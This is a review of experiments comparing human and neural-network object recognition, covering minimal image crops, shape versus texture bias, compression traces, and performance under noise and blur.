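| Network's recognition rate | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Human recognition fails at the step from 41 to 33 pixels, where the recognition gap is 0.70 for people and 0.01 for the network. The network fails at the step from 64 to 51 pixels, where its gap is 0.90 and the human gap is 0.02. Either step alone would suggest that only people or only the network are sensitive to small changes.

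Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a network in place of the human participants. They chose BagNet-33, the same kind of patch network they had trained on closed loops, because it can process crops as small as 33 by 33 pixels. If BagNet gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.5 for the whole picture, the program made reduced versions of it, called descendants, by cropping it or lowering its resolution. It kept the descendant with the highest probability and repeated the process until every descendant fell below 0.5. The gap was the difference in probability between the last recognised crop and its best descendant. This measure is stricter than the original, which used the worst descendant.

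On the pictures from the original study, BagNet's average gap was 0.99. For the picture of glasses, BagNet's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. Funke and colleagues also found a large gap on a sample of ImageNet photographs, and the result hardly changed when they allowed crops at every position instead of only the corners.

BagNet's gap does not mean that it is more sensitive than people. The human figure averages over many people, whose individual limits probably differ a little, and this smooths the drop. The BagNet figure is the confidence of a single network, and networks of this kind tend to be overconfident. The 0.99 also rests on only three of the ten pictures, because one had no suitable ImageNet class and BagNet did not recognise the other six well enough to start the search. The ImageNet sample is firmer evidence, since BagNet recognised about 60% of its 1,000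 photographs well enough.

Another weakness is that Funke and colleagues changed the model as well as the selection, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.99 can't be entirely due to who selected the crops. But their main point doesn't depend on that comparison. Ullman and colleagues had inferred from a small gap on human-selected crops that machine vision lacks a sharp limit of its own, but BagNet clearly has one.

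Other networks also show a sharp drop in recognition as the crop shrinks. In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) trained 16 networks on pictures 32 pixels wide, one for each patch size from the full 32 pixels down to 2. Each network had to classify a picture from its single most informative patch. In 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between two neighbouring sizes. The largest drop averaged about 0.62 for greyscale pictures. Picking the largest of 15 steps inflates that average, and some of the change may come from switching between separately trained networks. Still, each network was trained on patches of the size it was tested on, so unfamiliarity with small crops can't easily explain the drops.

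### Crops selected by network failure

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, had already run the reverse test, in which people see crops at the limit of what a network can recognise. They tested three CNNs on every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They called a region fragile if moving it by one pixel or shrinking it by two pixels changed the network's answer from right to wrong or wrong to right.

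The researchers then showed 40 of these pairs to people, with separate groups of 20 for the region that the network had classified correctly and for its altered version. People's success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56. Together with the earlier results, this gives a gap for each observer on each kind of crop:

| | Crops selected by people's failures | Crops selected by networks' failures |
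|---|---|---|
| People's gap | 0.71 (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.145 (Srivastava and colleagues) |
| Machines' gap | 0.14 (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.56 (Srivastava and colleagues), 0.99 (Funke and colleagues) |

In both columns, the gap is larger for the observer whose failures were used to select the crops. The gap sizes are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and Srivastava and colleagues removed two pixels while Ullman and colleagues removed a fifth of the crop. Funke and colleagues point out that the original reasoning, applied to the right-hand column, would imply that people lack features critical for recognition. Nobody would accept that conclusion, so the same reasoning can't support the claim about machines.

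The problem arises whenever one observer's failures select the test items. Those items are hard for that observer, but another observer may find them easy or may already have failed at much larger crops. Using the same answers to select a crop and to measure the gap makes the bias worse, because some descendants will fall below 50% only through chance lapses by a few participants, and a new group would do better on them. For a fair comparison, the experimenter can let each observer select a set of items, test both observers on both sets and collect fresh answers for the measurement. Alternatively, the experimenter can fix the crop sizes in advance and compare how performance declines over the whole range.

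### Whether people and networks end with the same crops

The criticism does not settle whether people and networks need the same parts of the picture. Funke and colleagues accept that the precise minimal features differ, and Srivastava and colleagues compared them directly on six of the original pictures. For crops of similar size, people had 5.3 minimal images per picture and the network had 13.4. In every picture, the area shared by the two sets of crops was under 6% of the total area they covered. People's crops centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, whereas many of the network's contained mostly background.

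That figure probably exaggerates the difference. The network search covered every position, but the human search followed only the corner crops of patches that people had already recognised, so it could not have found many of the network's locations. The paper also doesn't report the overlap between two networks, or between two groups of people, for comparison. The difference in content is more persuasive, because a region of background that shows no part of the eagle would be of little use to a person wherever the search started.

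Networks also seem to fail on much larger crops than people do. Human minimal images can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. For ResNet, almost one region in 50 was fragile to slight shrinking even when its side was 80% of the picture's shorter side. This count covers all regions of that size, so it avoids the selection problem, but nobody has made the same exhaustive count with people.

Shrinking or moving a region corrected a network's answer about as often as it made the answer wrong. This suggests that many of the changes are erratic, whereas a minimal image in the original sense has barely enough evidence to be recognised. A further experiment ruled out the explanation that networks are merely sensitive to an object's position. When the researchers moved a picture across a black background, a change in a small CNN's design cut the share of one-pixel moves that changed its answer from 75%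 to 10%. But about 65% of regions of the same nominal size remained fragile when the researchers moved the crop itself, which adds pixels at one edge and removes them at the opposite edge.

Small pieces of an object can be enough for a network, too. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that CNNs trained on sketches, which offer little texture, gained little from combining information over areas larger than 47 by 47 pixels, so the features they needed covered at most about 4–5% of the image. People and networks still differ in which small pieces are sufficient. Human-selected crops can't show whether people are better at using fragments in general, because the search for these crops stops wherever people fail and never reaches a smaller crop that a network might recognise and people might not.

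### A replication with a newer model

Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues repeated the experiment with video in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026). They used 36 short clips of kitchen actions, filmed from the actor's viewpoint, and cropped them towards the corners in up to seven steps. Several thousand people typed up to three words to describe what they saw. The model, Side4Video, builds on the image encoder of CLIP, a VLM, and had trained on 67,179 other clips from the same collection.

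Human recognition fell by 31 to 43 percentage points between the minimal crops and their descendants, depending on the action. The model's confidence fell by at most 19 points, and for the action "close" it rose by about 2. These figures resemble the original ones, but the crops were again selected using people's failures, so the comparison between people and the model has the same weakness.

The model's confidence may also have been too low to fall much further. For "put", a minimal crop counted as recognised at a confidence of only about 0.15, a cut-off chosen so that the model recognised as many crops as people did. For "serve", the average change in confidence was 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01, as expected if the model gave the correct verb almost no probability in either crop. Half of the clips were chosen because another action-recognition model had failed to put the correct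 label among its top five guesses, which makes such low confidence more likely.

The study has better evidence about what people and the model rely on. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues outlined the hand performing the action, the object it handled and the other objects in view, then measured how much of each remained in every crop. When people went from right to wrong, the crop had removed an average of 24% of the handled object's original visible area. When the model did so, the crop had removed an average of 14.4%, barely more than the 13.7% removed when its answer stayed correct, so losing the object doesn't explain the model's errors.

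In one clip of someone putting something down, the model changed its answer from "put" to "close" when a crop kept most of the hand and object but removed 96% of the surrounding objects. Another crop of the same clip kept 79% of the surroundings but only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand, so a person would see almost nothing useful except the kitchen. The model still answered "put" for that crop.

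This pattern is weaker in the averages. Crops that made the model go wrong had removed on average 9.7% of the surrounding objects' area, compared with 5.9% for crops that corrected an earlier error. People may also have depended more on the object because they had to name it along with the action, whereas the model only had to choose a verb. The scoring weighted the action more heavily, but the object still counted towards the match.

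## Images in which shape and texture point to different answers

Crops and heatmaps don't show whether an answer depends on an object's shape or its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They concluded that people go by the shape and CNNs by the texture. This became one of the most influential claims about how human and machine vision differ. Researchers still use the test, although later experiments have cast doubt on what it measures.

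### Making and scoring the images

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread evenly over sixteen categories. They defined a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of elephant skin. For bottles, which have no comparable surface texture, they used a picture crowded with bottles. All four CNNs in the study classified all of these source pictures correctly.

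The researchers then combined the pictures in pairs using style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image until it matches the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of the other, as measured by a CNN's responses. One result was a cat's outline covered in elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labelled an Indian elephant with 64% confidence. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They left the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category out of their analysis.

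Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked one of sixteen icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that name the shape or the texture, as *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) explains. A network that named the shape on 180 images, the texture on 420 and something else on 600 would have a shape bias of 0.30.

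People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. But these pictures look so unlike the training photographs that unfamiliarity alone could explain the errors, so Geirhos and colleagues relied instead on images in which shape and texture conflict.

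In one control, the researchers told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture. People still showed a substantial shape bias, which the researchers took as a sign that shape is very hard to ignore. In another control, they made conflict images without style transfer, by filling an object's silhouette with another object's texture on a white background. People again favoured the shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

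### Retraining on stylised photographs

To find out whether the preference came from the design of CNNs or from their training, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to give every photograph in ImageNet the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Patch networks such as BagNet did much worse on these images. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of stylised ones, even after training on stylised images.

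A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture after ordinary training, so the architecture doesn't make a preference for texture unavoidable. Training on stylised photographs also transferred better to ordinary ones than the reverse. The correct label was in the top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 16.4% when the ordinary network was tested on stylised ones.

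The network trained only on stylised photographs gave fewer correct first answers on ordinary photographs, with the share falling from 76.1% to 60.2%, though training on both collections and then again on the ordinary one brought it to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised photographs coped better with most distortions, apart from blur, and Geirhos and colleagues credit its use of shape. That explanation is uncertain, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite earlier evidence that stylised training can make a network more robust independently of its shape bias.

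### What newer models score

Several later models come much closer to the human figure. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to recover pictures from noise using a text description. To classify an image with these models, the researchers added noise to it, had the model reconstruct it once for each possible label, and chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. The third generator, Parti, can compute directly how probable an image is given a label.

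The table gives each model's shape bias and its average error consistency with people over 17 sets of difficult images.

| Model | Shape bias | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.23 |
| ViT with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one wording per label | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 wordings per label | 57% | 0.28 |
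| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and test | 78% | 0.18 |

The generators' scores are within or very close to the range for individual people, 92% to 99%. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was responsible, because it hides fine texture more than outlines. When they trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 with similar noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy on the difficult images fell from 56% to 43%, and its errors became slightly less like people's. Evidently, a network can develop a preference for shape almost as strong as people's without recognising objects more as people do.

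Changing only the wording of the labels moved CLIP's shape bias by 23 percentage points, with the same image encoder. The score therefore depends on the labels as well as the visual part of the model.

VLMs that answer questions fall between these extremes. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports shape biases of about 53% to 74% for VLMs from 2024 or earlier. Most exceeded the roughly 60% of a CLIP encoder that many of them use. Chang Ortega and colleagues add that the preference for shape or texture varies greatly between object categories, which a single average hides.

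### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the original experiment. First, the texture in a conflict image also carries colours and pieces of outline. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from the whole image receives more evidence for the texture. The weaker preference for texture in the filled silhouettes, where the background stayed white, fits this objection. Third, the icons that people clicked showed object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

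The textures may also have been hard for people to identify. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. So someone who is told to report the texture but clicks on the cat may be unable to ignore the shape, or may not recognise the elephant skin. Failure to recognise textures could also explain part of the human score of 96%.

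Networks often named neither the shape's class nor the texture's. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs answer with any ImageNet label, the networks named the shape's class on 4% of images and the texture's class on 21%, on average. With a restricted list of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

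Shape bias is a ratio, and it can also rise while a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' internal numbers with less and less precision, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on conflict images went up. On a new set of pictures that present shape and texture separately, the same networks became less sensitive to both. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these pictures and 0.77 on the original conflict images. The lower figure also depends on the choice of pictures, because the researchers picked half of the categories for their distinctive shapes and half for their distinctive textures.

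Even flawless conflict images would measure only preference, which is the cue a model follows when two cues conflict. Burgert and colleagues distinguish this from reliance, which is how much accuracy a model loses without a cue. A model may follow a cue because the cue is conspicuous, even if removing it would barely reduce accuracy.

Suppose a hypothetical network answers from the texture whenever it recognises one, and otherwise from the shape. In 100 ordinary photographs, it recognises the shape in 90 but the texture in only 40, because many objects have no distinctive surface. It recognises at least one cue in every photograph, and the cues never disagree. The network therefore answers from texture in 40 photographs and from shape in 60, even though it would always choose texture in an image where it recognised both cues and they conflicted.

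| Pictures | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflict images with two recognisable cues | Texture answer every time, shape bias 0 |
| Ordinary photographs | 100 of 100 correct |
| The same photographs without texture | 90 correct |
| The same photographs without shape | 40 correct |

When shape and texture conflict, the network always classifies by texture, yet it loses 60 points when shape is removed and 10 when texture is removed. The conflict images do not reveal this reliance on shape because they all contain a texture that the network recognises, whereas most ordinary photographs do not.

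Removing a cue can also fail to reveal that a network uses it. The network classified 40 of the ordinary photographs by texture, but on 30 of them the shape would have led to the same answer, so removing the texture did not change the answer. When removing a cue reduces accuracy only slightly, the network can manage without that cue but may still use it when it is present.

### Removing one cue at a time

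Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs, 50 in each of sixteen categories, to measure reliance on shape, texture and colour. They suppressed an object's overall shape by cutting the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the object's parts, which they call its local shape. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

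Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
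| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept without local shape, though EfficientNet, another CNN, still depended heavily on it. CLIP's results were close to people's in every condition.

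Without texture, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5%. The network relied on texture far more than people did, though it relied on local shape even more than on texture. Shuffling nine large tiles did little harm to the accuracy of people or most networks, so neither relied much on the overall arrangement of the object.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them. The filter leaves some texture, shuffling leaves some shape, and the edges of the tiles may themselves disrupt a network. Some of the networks may also have seen similar alterations during training. The researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the set may suit that network's way of classifying images unusually well.

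A more serious problem for the conclusion about texture is that the changes were not equally strong. In the researchers' checks, a filter with nearly the same settings as the one in the experiment left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the measured shape. A larger drop in performance after the shuffle therefore doesn't prove that an observer relies more on shape than on texture. Comparing observers within a column is safer because they were all tested with the same changes.

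The shuffle may also have destroyed some texture. Each tile was about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling would break up any coarser pattern, such as the patches on a giraffe. The checks for texture measured only fine variation and would not have detected this loss. The two groups also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call small-scale structure, and both sets of results are compatible with a basic CNN depending on such structure more than people do.

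The cues a network relies on also depend on its training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, it relied heavily on texture, but for most of the medical datasets they tried, it relied heavily on colour. Fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns, so texture may be good evidence of what an aerial image shows.

### Traces of cameras and compression

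People can see shapes and textures, but they rarely notice another cue, the faint traces that a camera or later processing leaves in the pixels. One source of these traces is JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this cue in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use.

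An earlier study by the same group, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), tested 47 encoders and found such traces in many of them. A simple classifier using the features of some encoders trained on images and text identified which of six compression levels an image had with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by guessing.

They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to pick out the other camera's photograph of the same subject from photographs of different subjects. Encoders could achieve nearly perfect accuracy when the photographs of different subjects came from the same type of camera as the correct match, but could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph. The shared camera type made the encoder represent photographs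 of different subjects as more similar.

Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders learn these traces because the traces correlate with what the pictures show. In a large web collection, for instance, photographs with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between JPEG settings and labels is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

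To test the idea, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressed the training photographs. They varied the share of photographs that received their class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the share rose, the network's features contained more information about compression, as well as about resizing and camera make, neither of which the researchers had manipulated.

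When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on those recompressed according to the same scheme, as one would expect if the network had learned a shortcut. With no link, compression could be predicted from the network's features barely better than chance, and less well than after training on the original photographs. The weak association in ImageNet may therefore be enough for a network to learn something about compression, although recompressing every photograph could also have masked traces of earlier compression.

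How a photograph had been compressed or resized had little effect on recognition after ordinary training. A classifier using the features of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet identified the level of compression 37.3% of the time, about twice the chance rate. The researchers then classified test photographs by finding the labelled photographs with the most similar features. In one arrangement, only labelled photographs of the correct class shared the test photograph's compression, and in the other, only those of wrong classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two arrangements, and by 4.2 points in the equivalent test for resizing.

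Conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, so ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% gives reason to expect errors on photographs where the texture is misleading. It does not mean that the network recognises 78% of ordinary objects by their texture, because in ordinary photographs the two cues usually agree, and one of them is often weak or missing.

Another way to test whether traces matter is to make a network less sensitive to them. Stojnić and colleagues added random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur to the training of a ResNet-50. This cut the effect of compression from 2.7 points to 1.4 and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.9 points, but raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The improvement on sketches may have come from ignoring the traces, or from relying less on colour and fine texture, which the added changes also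 weaken and which sketches mostly lack.

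## Recognition as noise, blur and low contrast weaken the signal

Fog, dim light and a poor lens weaken all of a picture's cues, though not equally, rather than setting them against one another. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly people and three CNNs lose the ability to recognise objects as such degradation increases.

Participants looked at a fixation square for 300 milliseconds and then saw the image for 200 milliseconds. A patch of noise, called a mask, replaced the image for 200 milliseconds, and participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons. The researchers used the mask because it limits feedback from later to earlier stages of vision in the brain, and AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 pass information in one direction only. The human scores therefore measure recognition from a single brief glance,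 and people might do better with more time.

Each experiment had only three to five participants, but each completed at least 1,280 trials. People and networks classified photographs from the same pool, degraded in the same way, but each participant saw a separate random selection. The results therefore compare accuracy at each level of degradation, not errors on particular photographs. All sixteen categories had the same number of photographs, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

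### Accuracy at different levels of damage

For the noise test, the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 30% and changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. A noise width of 0.1 means a change of up to 0.1 in either direction, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At 30% contrast the picture spans only 0.3 of that scale, so this is a lot of noise relative to the picture.

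| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on the clean grey pictures, but its accuracy fell by half at a noise level that lowered people's accuracy by about five points.

Lowering the contrast produced a much smaller gap between people and networks. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet classified between 91% and 94% of the images correctly, and AlexNet classified 84%. As the contrast fell, accuracy declined faster for AlexNet and GoogLeNet than for people, but not for VGG-16. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 classified 17.5% of the images correctly, while people and the other two networks were at chance. Removing colour lowered the networks' accuracy by about five percentage points and people's by about two.

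A weak signal was evidently not the networks' main difficulty. Lower contrast shrinks every difference in brightness by the same factor and leaves the patterns intact, whereas noise adds a fine pattern. Noise would therefore impair a network more than low contrast if the network relied on fine patterns. These results fit that explanation but do not prove it.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of damage and 82,880 human trials in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They tested GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and the much deeper ResNet-152. The networks matched people on changes of colour, were slightly worse at low contrast, and fell further behind on noise, blur, rotation and pictures reduced to fine detail. They also did much worse on eidolons, which are distortions designed to resemble what people see out of the corner of the eye.

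Some of the difficulty at low contrast came from the file format. The researchers had saved the images as JPEG files, and the networks did better on images saved in a lossless format. Three people they retested also improved, by 2.7 points.

### Answers that collapse onto one category

Both papers report that the errors of people and networks diverge as the signal weakens. Their evidence is how evenly each observer spreads its answers over the sixteen categories, measured by entropy:

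H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of answers that name category i. Entropy is 4 bits for an observer who uses all sixteen categories equally, 1 bit for one who splits answers evenly between two, and 0 for one who always gives the same answer.

People continued to use all the categories even when they could recognise very little, while the networks used fewer and fewer as the signal weakened. At a noise width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" almost every time. ResNet-152 also favoured "bottle" under strong noise, but chose "dog" or "bird" when the researchers scrambled the positions of an image's components. These were not the most common categories in the training data, so the networks were not simply choosing the most likely answer.

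Dodge and Karam (2017) saw the same collapse in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, which tested recognition of ten dog breeds. Under heavy noise or blur, networks trained on clean pictures assigned most images to one or two breeds.

Accuracy alone would not reveal this, because always answering "bottle" and guessing at random both score 6.25%. The collapse suggests that the noise itself acts as evidence for a particular label. The human responses are harder to interpret, since participants were told to guess when unsure, and someone who sees only grey speckle may vary the guesses because repeating one answer feels wrong. Entropy also doesn't show whether people and networks fail on the same pictures.

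### Training on the distortion

Networks that fail on noisy pictures may be unable to learn to recognise objects through noise, or they may not have been trained to. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions, using about a fifth of the ImageNet training photographs. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the objects, and an ordinary CNN could learn to use it.

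But the networks generalized poorly to distortions they hadn't been trained on. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few others and worsened it on some.

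Training on a wider variety of distortions did not make networks accurate on a new one. The researchers trained two further networks on every distortion except one, leaving out uniform noise for the first and salt-and-pepper noise for the second. Both networks became accurate on all eight distortions they were trained on. They scored only 11% to 14% on the missing kind of noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

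The researchers contrast this with human vision, which copes with many of these manipulations although people don't meet them in daily life. The comparison is incomplete for salt-and-pepper noise, which they tested on people only informally. The experiment rules out lost information as the reason for the networks' failures, and shows that a network can master one distortion without becoming tolerant of noise in general. It doesn't identify the cue that each network learned.

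Dodge and Karam had obtained a result less favourable to trained networks, with people remaining well ahead of three CNNs adapted to noise or blur. The two findings are compatible because the experimental conditions favoured opposite sides. Dodge and Karam had only 250 training pictures for their ten breeds, while their 15 participants had no brief time limit and could look at labelled examples of each breed while deciding. Whether people or networks do better on degraded pictures depends on how much training the network has had and how long people may look.

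Dodge and Karam also checked whether people and networks mixed up the same breeds, and found little correlation between their errors. At low levels of damage, people made too few errors for a reliable comparison.

Blur is a special case because people have plenty of experience with it. Infants see poorly at first, and adults constantly see things out of focus. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) tested whether similar experience would make a network's vision more like a human's. They trained AlexNet on 40,517 photographs in four ways: with only sharp pictures, with only blurred pictures, with an equal mix of both throughout, and with pictures that went from blurred to sharp, as an infant's sight does.

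Only training on a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures made the network about as tolerant of blur as the 170 people who classified the same pictures online, even at strengths of blur that the training did not include. The network trained on blurred pictures alone did well only near the strength of blur used in its training. The infant-like schedule brought little improvement over training on sharp pictures alone.

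Yoshihara and colleagues also tested the networks on other kinds of altered picture. Some pictures kept only one narrow band of detail, which ranged from coarse to fine. The mixed training helped over a wider range of bands, but the network remained far behind people on the finest. Other pictures had grey squares over alternate tiles, which hide local detail but leave the overall layout visible. People in an earlier experiment had lost little accuracy on such pictures, but the networks lost a lot, and blur training made no difference. Blur training raised shape bias slightly, but it stayed well below the human level. Varying the strength of blur in training did not change these results, and neither did replacing the first layer with a model of the brain's primary visual cortex.

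The researchers also compared the network's internal activity for sharp and blurred versions of the same picture. The activity was similar through most of the network, whereas in the network trained on sharp pictures it became less similar from layer to layer. The mixed training thus seems to have produced features that work for both kinds of picture, rather than separate sets of units for each.

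These features carried over only partly to categories the network had not seen blurred. When the training included blurred pictures of every category but one, the network recognised 19% of blurred pictures from that category, compared with 78% for the others. When eight categories had no blurred pictures in training, it recognised only 5% of blurred pictures from those eight, slightly below chance. The training may have made this test unfairly hard. If only certain categories include blurred pictures, the network can learn to treat blur as evidence against the rest, alongside any general tolerance of blur.

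### Larger training sets

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models and changed the design so that several people saw exactly the same images. This allowed the researchers to calculate error consistency, the overlap between two observers' errors beyond what their accuracies predict. Their collection, model-vs-human, contains 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of images. Twelve sets come from the earlier degradations, and the other five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs in the style of paintings, and images with conflicting shape and texture.

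By then the best models had caught up with people in accuracy. On average over the 17 sets, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people, and a CNN called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, outperformed them by a large margin. Training set size mattered more than network design. Conventional CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet's roughly one million.

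Other changes to training helped less than many researchers had hoped. Adversarial training raised shape bias but made networks more vulnerable to ordinary image damage, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Networks that learned their features without labels behaved much like ordinary ones. Three of them coped better with noise and low contrast, but training with labels on the same altered pictures gave the same benefit.

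The models' errors did not become human-like at the same pace. Averaged over all 17 sets, models still agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict images and blurred photographs), but not on the other twelve. On sketches, CLIP and a CNN trained on 940 million images came close to the level of agreement between people.

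Geirhos and colleagues describe this as partial success, but some of the difference between the two groups of sets may be arithmetic. People were more accurate than the models on the five sets, while the best models were more accurate than people on the twelve. Error consistency has a lower maximum when two accuracies are further apart. In an invented example, a person gets 80% of the images right, and the model's errors overlap with the person's as much as they possibly can:

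| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ with the person |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.35 |

A model that improves from 40% to 70% could therefore become more consistent with the person simply by approaching the same accuracy, while the possible agreement shrinks for a model that improves from 80% to 95%. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* later reanalysed the same data, taking into account how difficult the images were for people.

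A large training set is also not enough to produce human-like errors. Noisy Student had high accuracy but low error consistency, while CLIP, with a training set of similar size, came closest to people overall. To test whether better labels explained CLIP's result, the researchers had CLIP relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this made the network no more robust. They also considered CLIP's method of learning from images and text, but a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 did very badly. The advantage appears to depend on combining that method with a vision transformer.

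The table shows the agreement between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks, measured by error consistency. BagNet-9 is the patch network limited to areas of 9 by 9 pixels.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painting style | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
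| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On most of these sets, the errors of two different architectures trained on the same photographs were far more alike than those of two copies of one architecture trained on different photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contain shortcuts that any sufficiently flexible network finds. This would explain why a vision transformer's errors so closely resemble a CNN's.

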